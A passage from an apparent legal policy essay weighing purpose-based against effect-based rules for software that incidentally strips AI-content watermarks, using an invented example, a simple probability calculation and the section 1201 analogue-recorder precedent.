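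The restorer passes every purpose test. Its maker did not design it to defeat watermarks and never mentions AI labels in advertisements, and most customers want it for old photographs. Under the reasoning in Cox, it would still pass even if a watermark's owner had warned the maker about the side effect. Purpose tests impose liability only on makers who aim to defeat a safeguard, so they don't cover tools that do so incidentally.

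The EU's exemption for standard editing could make the loss worse, because an AI restorer that qualifies can weaken the mark on a synthetic picture without having to add another. California might require a generative restorer with more than a million monthly users to mark every picture it alters. Viewers would then know that AI had been involved, but a restored family photograph would also carry an AI mark.

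### Why not ban the effect?

A purpose test may miss most lost watermarks. In the earlier invented example, purpose-built removers stripped the watermark from only 8,000 of the 208,000 texts that lost it, or less than 4 percent, although those 8,000 included all the deceptive texts.

An effect test would cover all 208,000 but would also ban much of the software people use every day. Since a screenshot can remove a provenance label, the test would apply to nearly every phone. It would also apply to file converters, translation software and JPEG AI.

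A program could become illegal without changing. Suppose a company introduces a fragile watermark that an existing photo editor destroys. The editor's maker may not even know the watermark exists. The company would gain the kind of control over other people's products that the Supreme Court refused to give Universal and Disney. It would also have less reason to build a stronger watermark, whereas the EU's approach requires providers to make their marks robust.

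A threshold would spare tools with small effects, but people could combine them. Suppose the law bans any program that removes a watermark from more than half of files. Two legal programs each remove it from 45 percent, and their effects are independent. The share of files that lose the watermark when someone uses both is

1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent, well above the limit.

Congress did write one narrow effect rule into section 1201. It required analogue video recorders to respond to a particular copy-control signal, whether or not they had been designed to ignore it. The law named the technology and gave manufacturers 18 months to comply. It exempted professional recorders and covered Beta recorders only if annual US sales reached 1,000. Congress also limited where copyright owners could use the signal, so they could not block home recording of ordinary free broadcasts. Software makers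 could comply with a similar rule for text watermarks only if they could test their programs, and most of them still have no access to Anthropic's detector.
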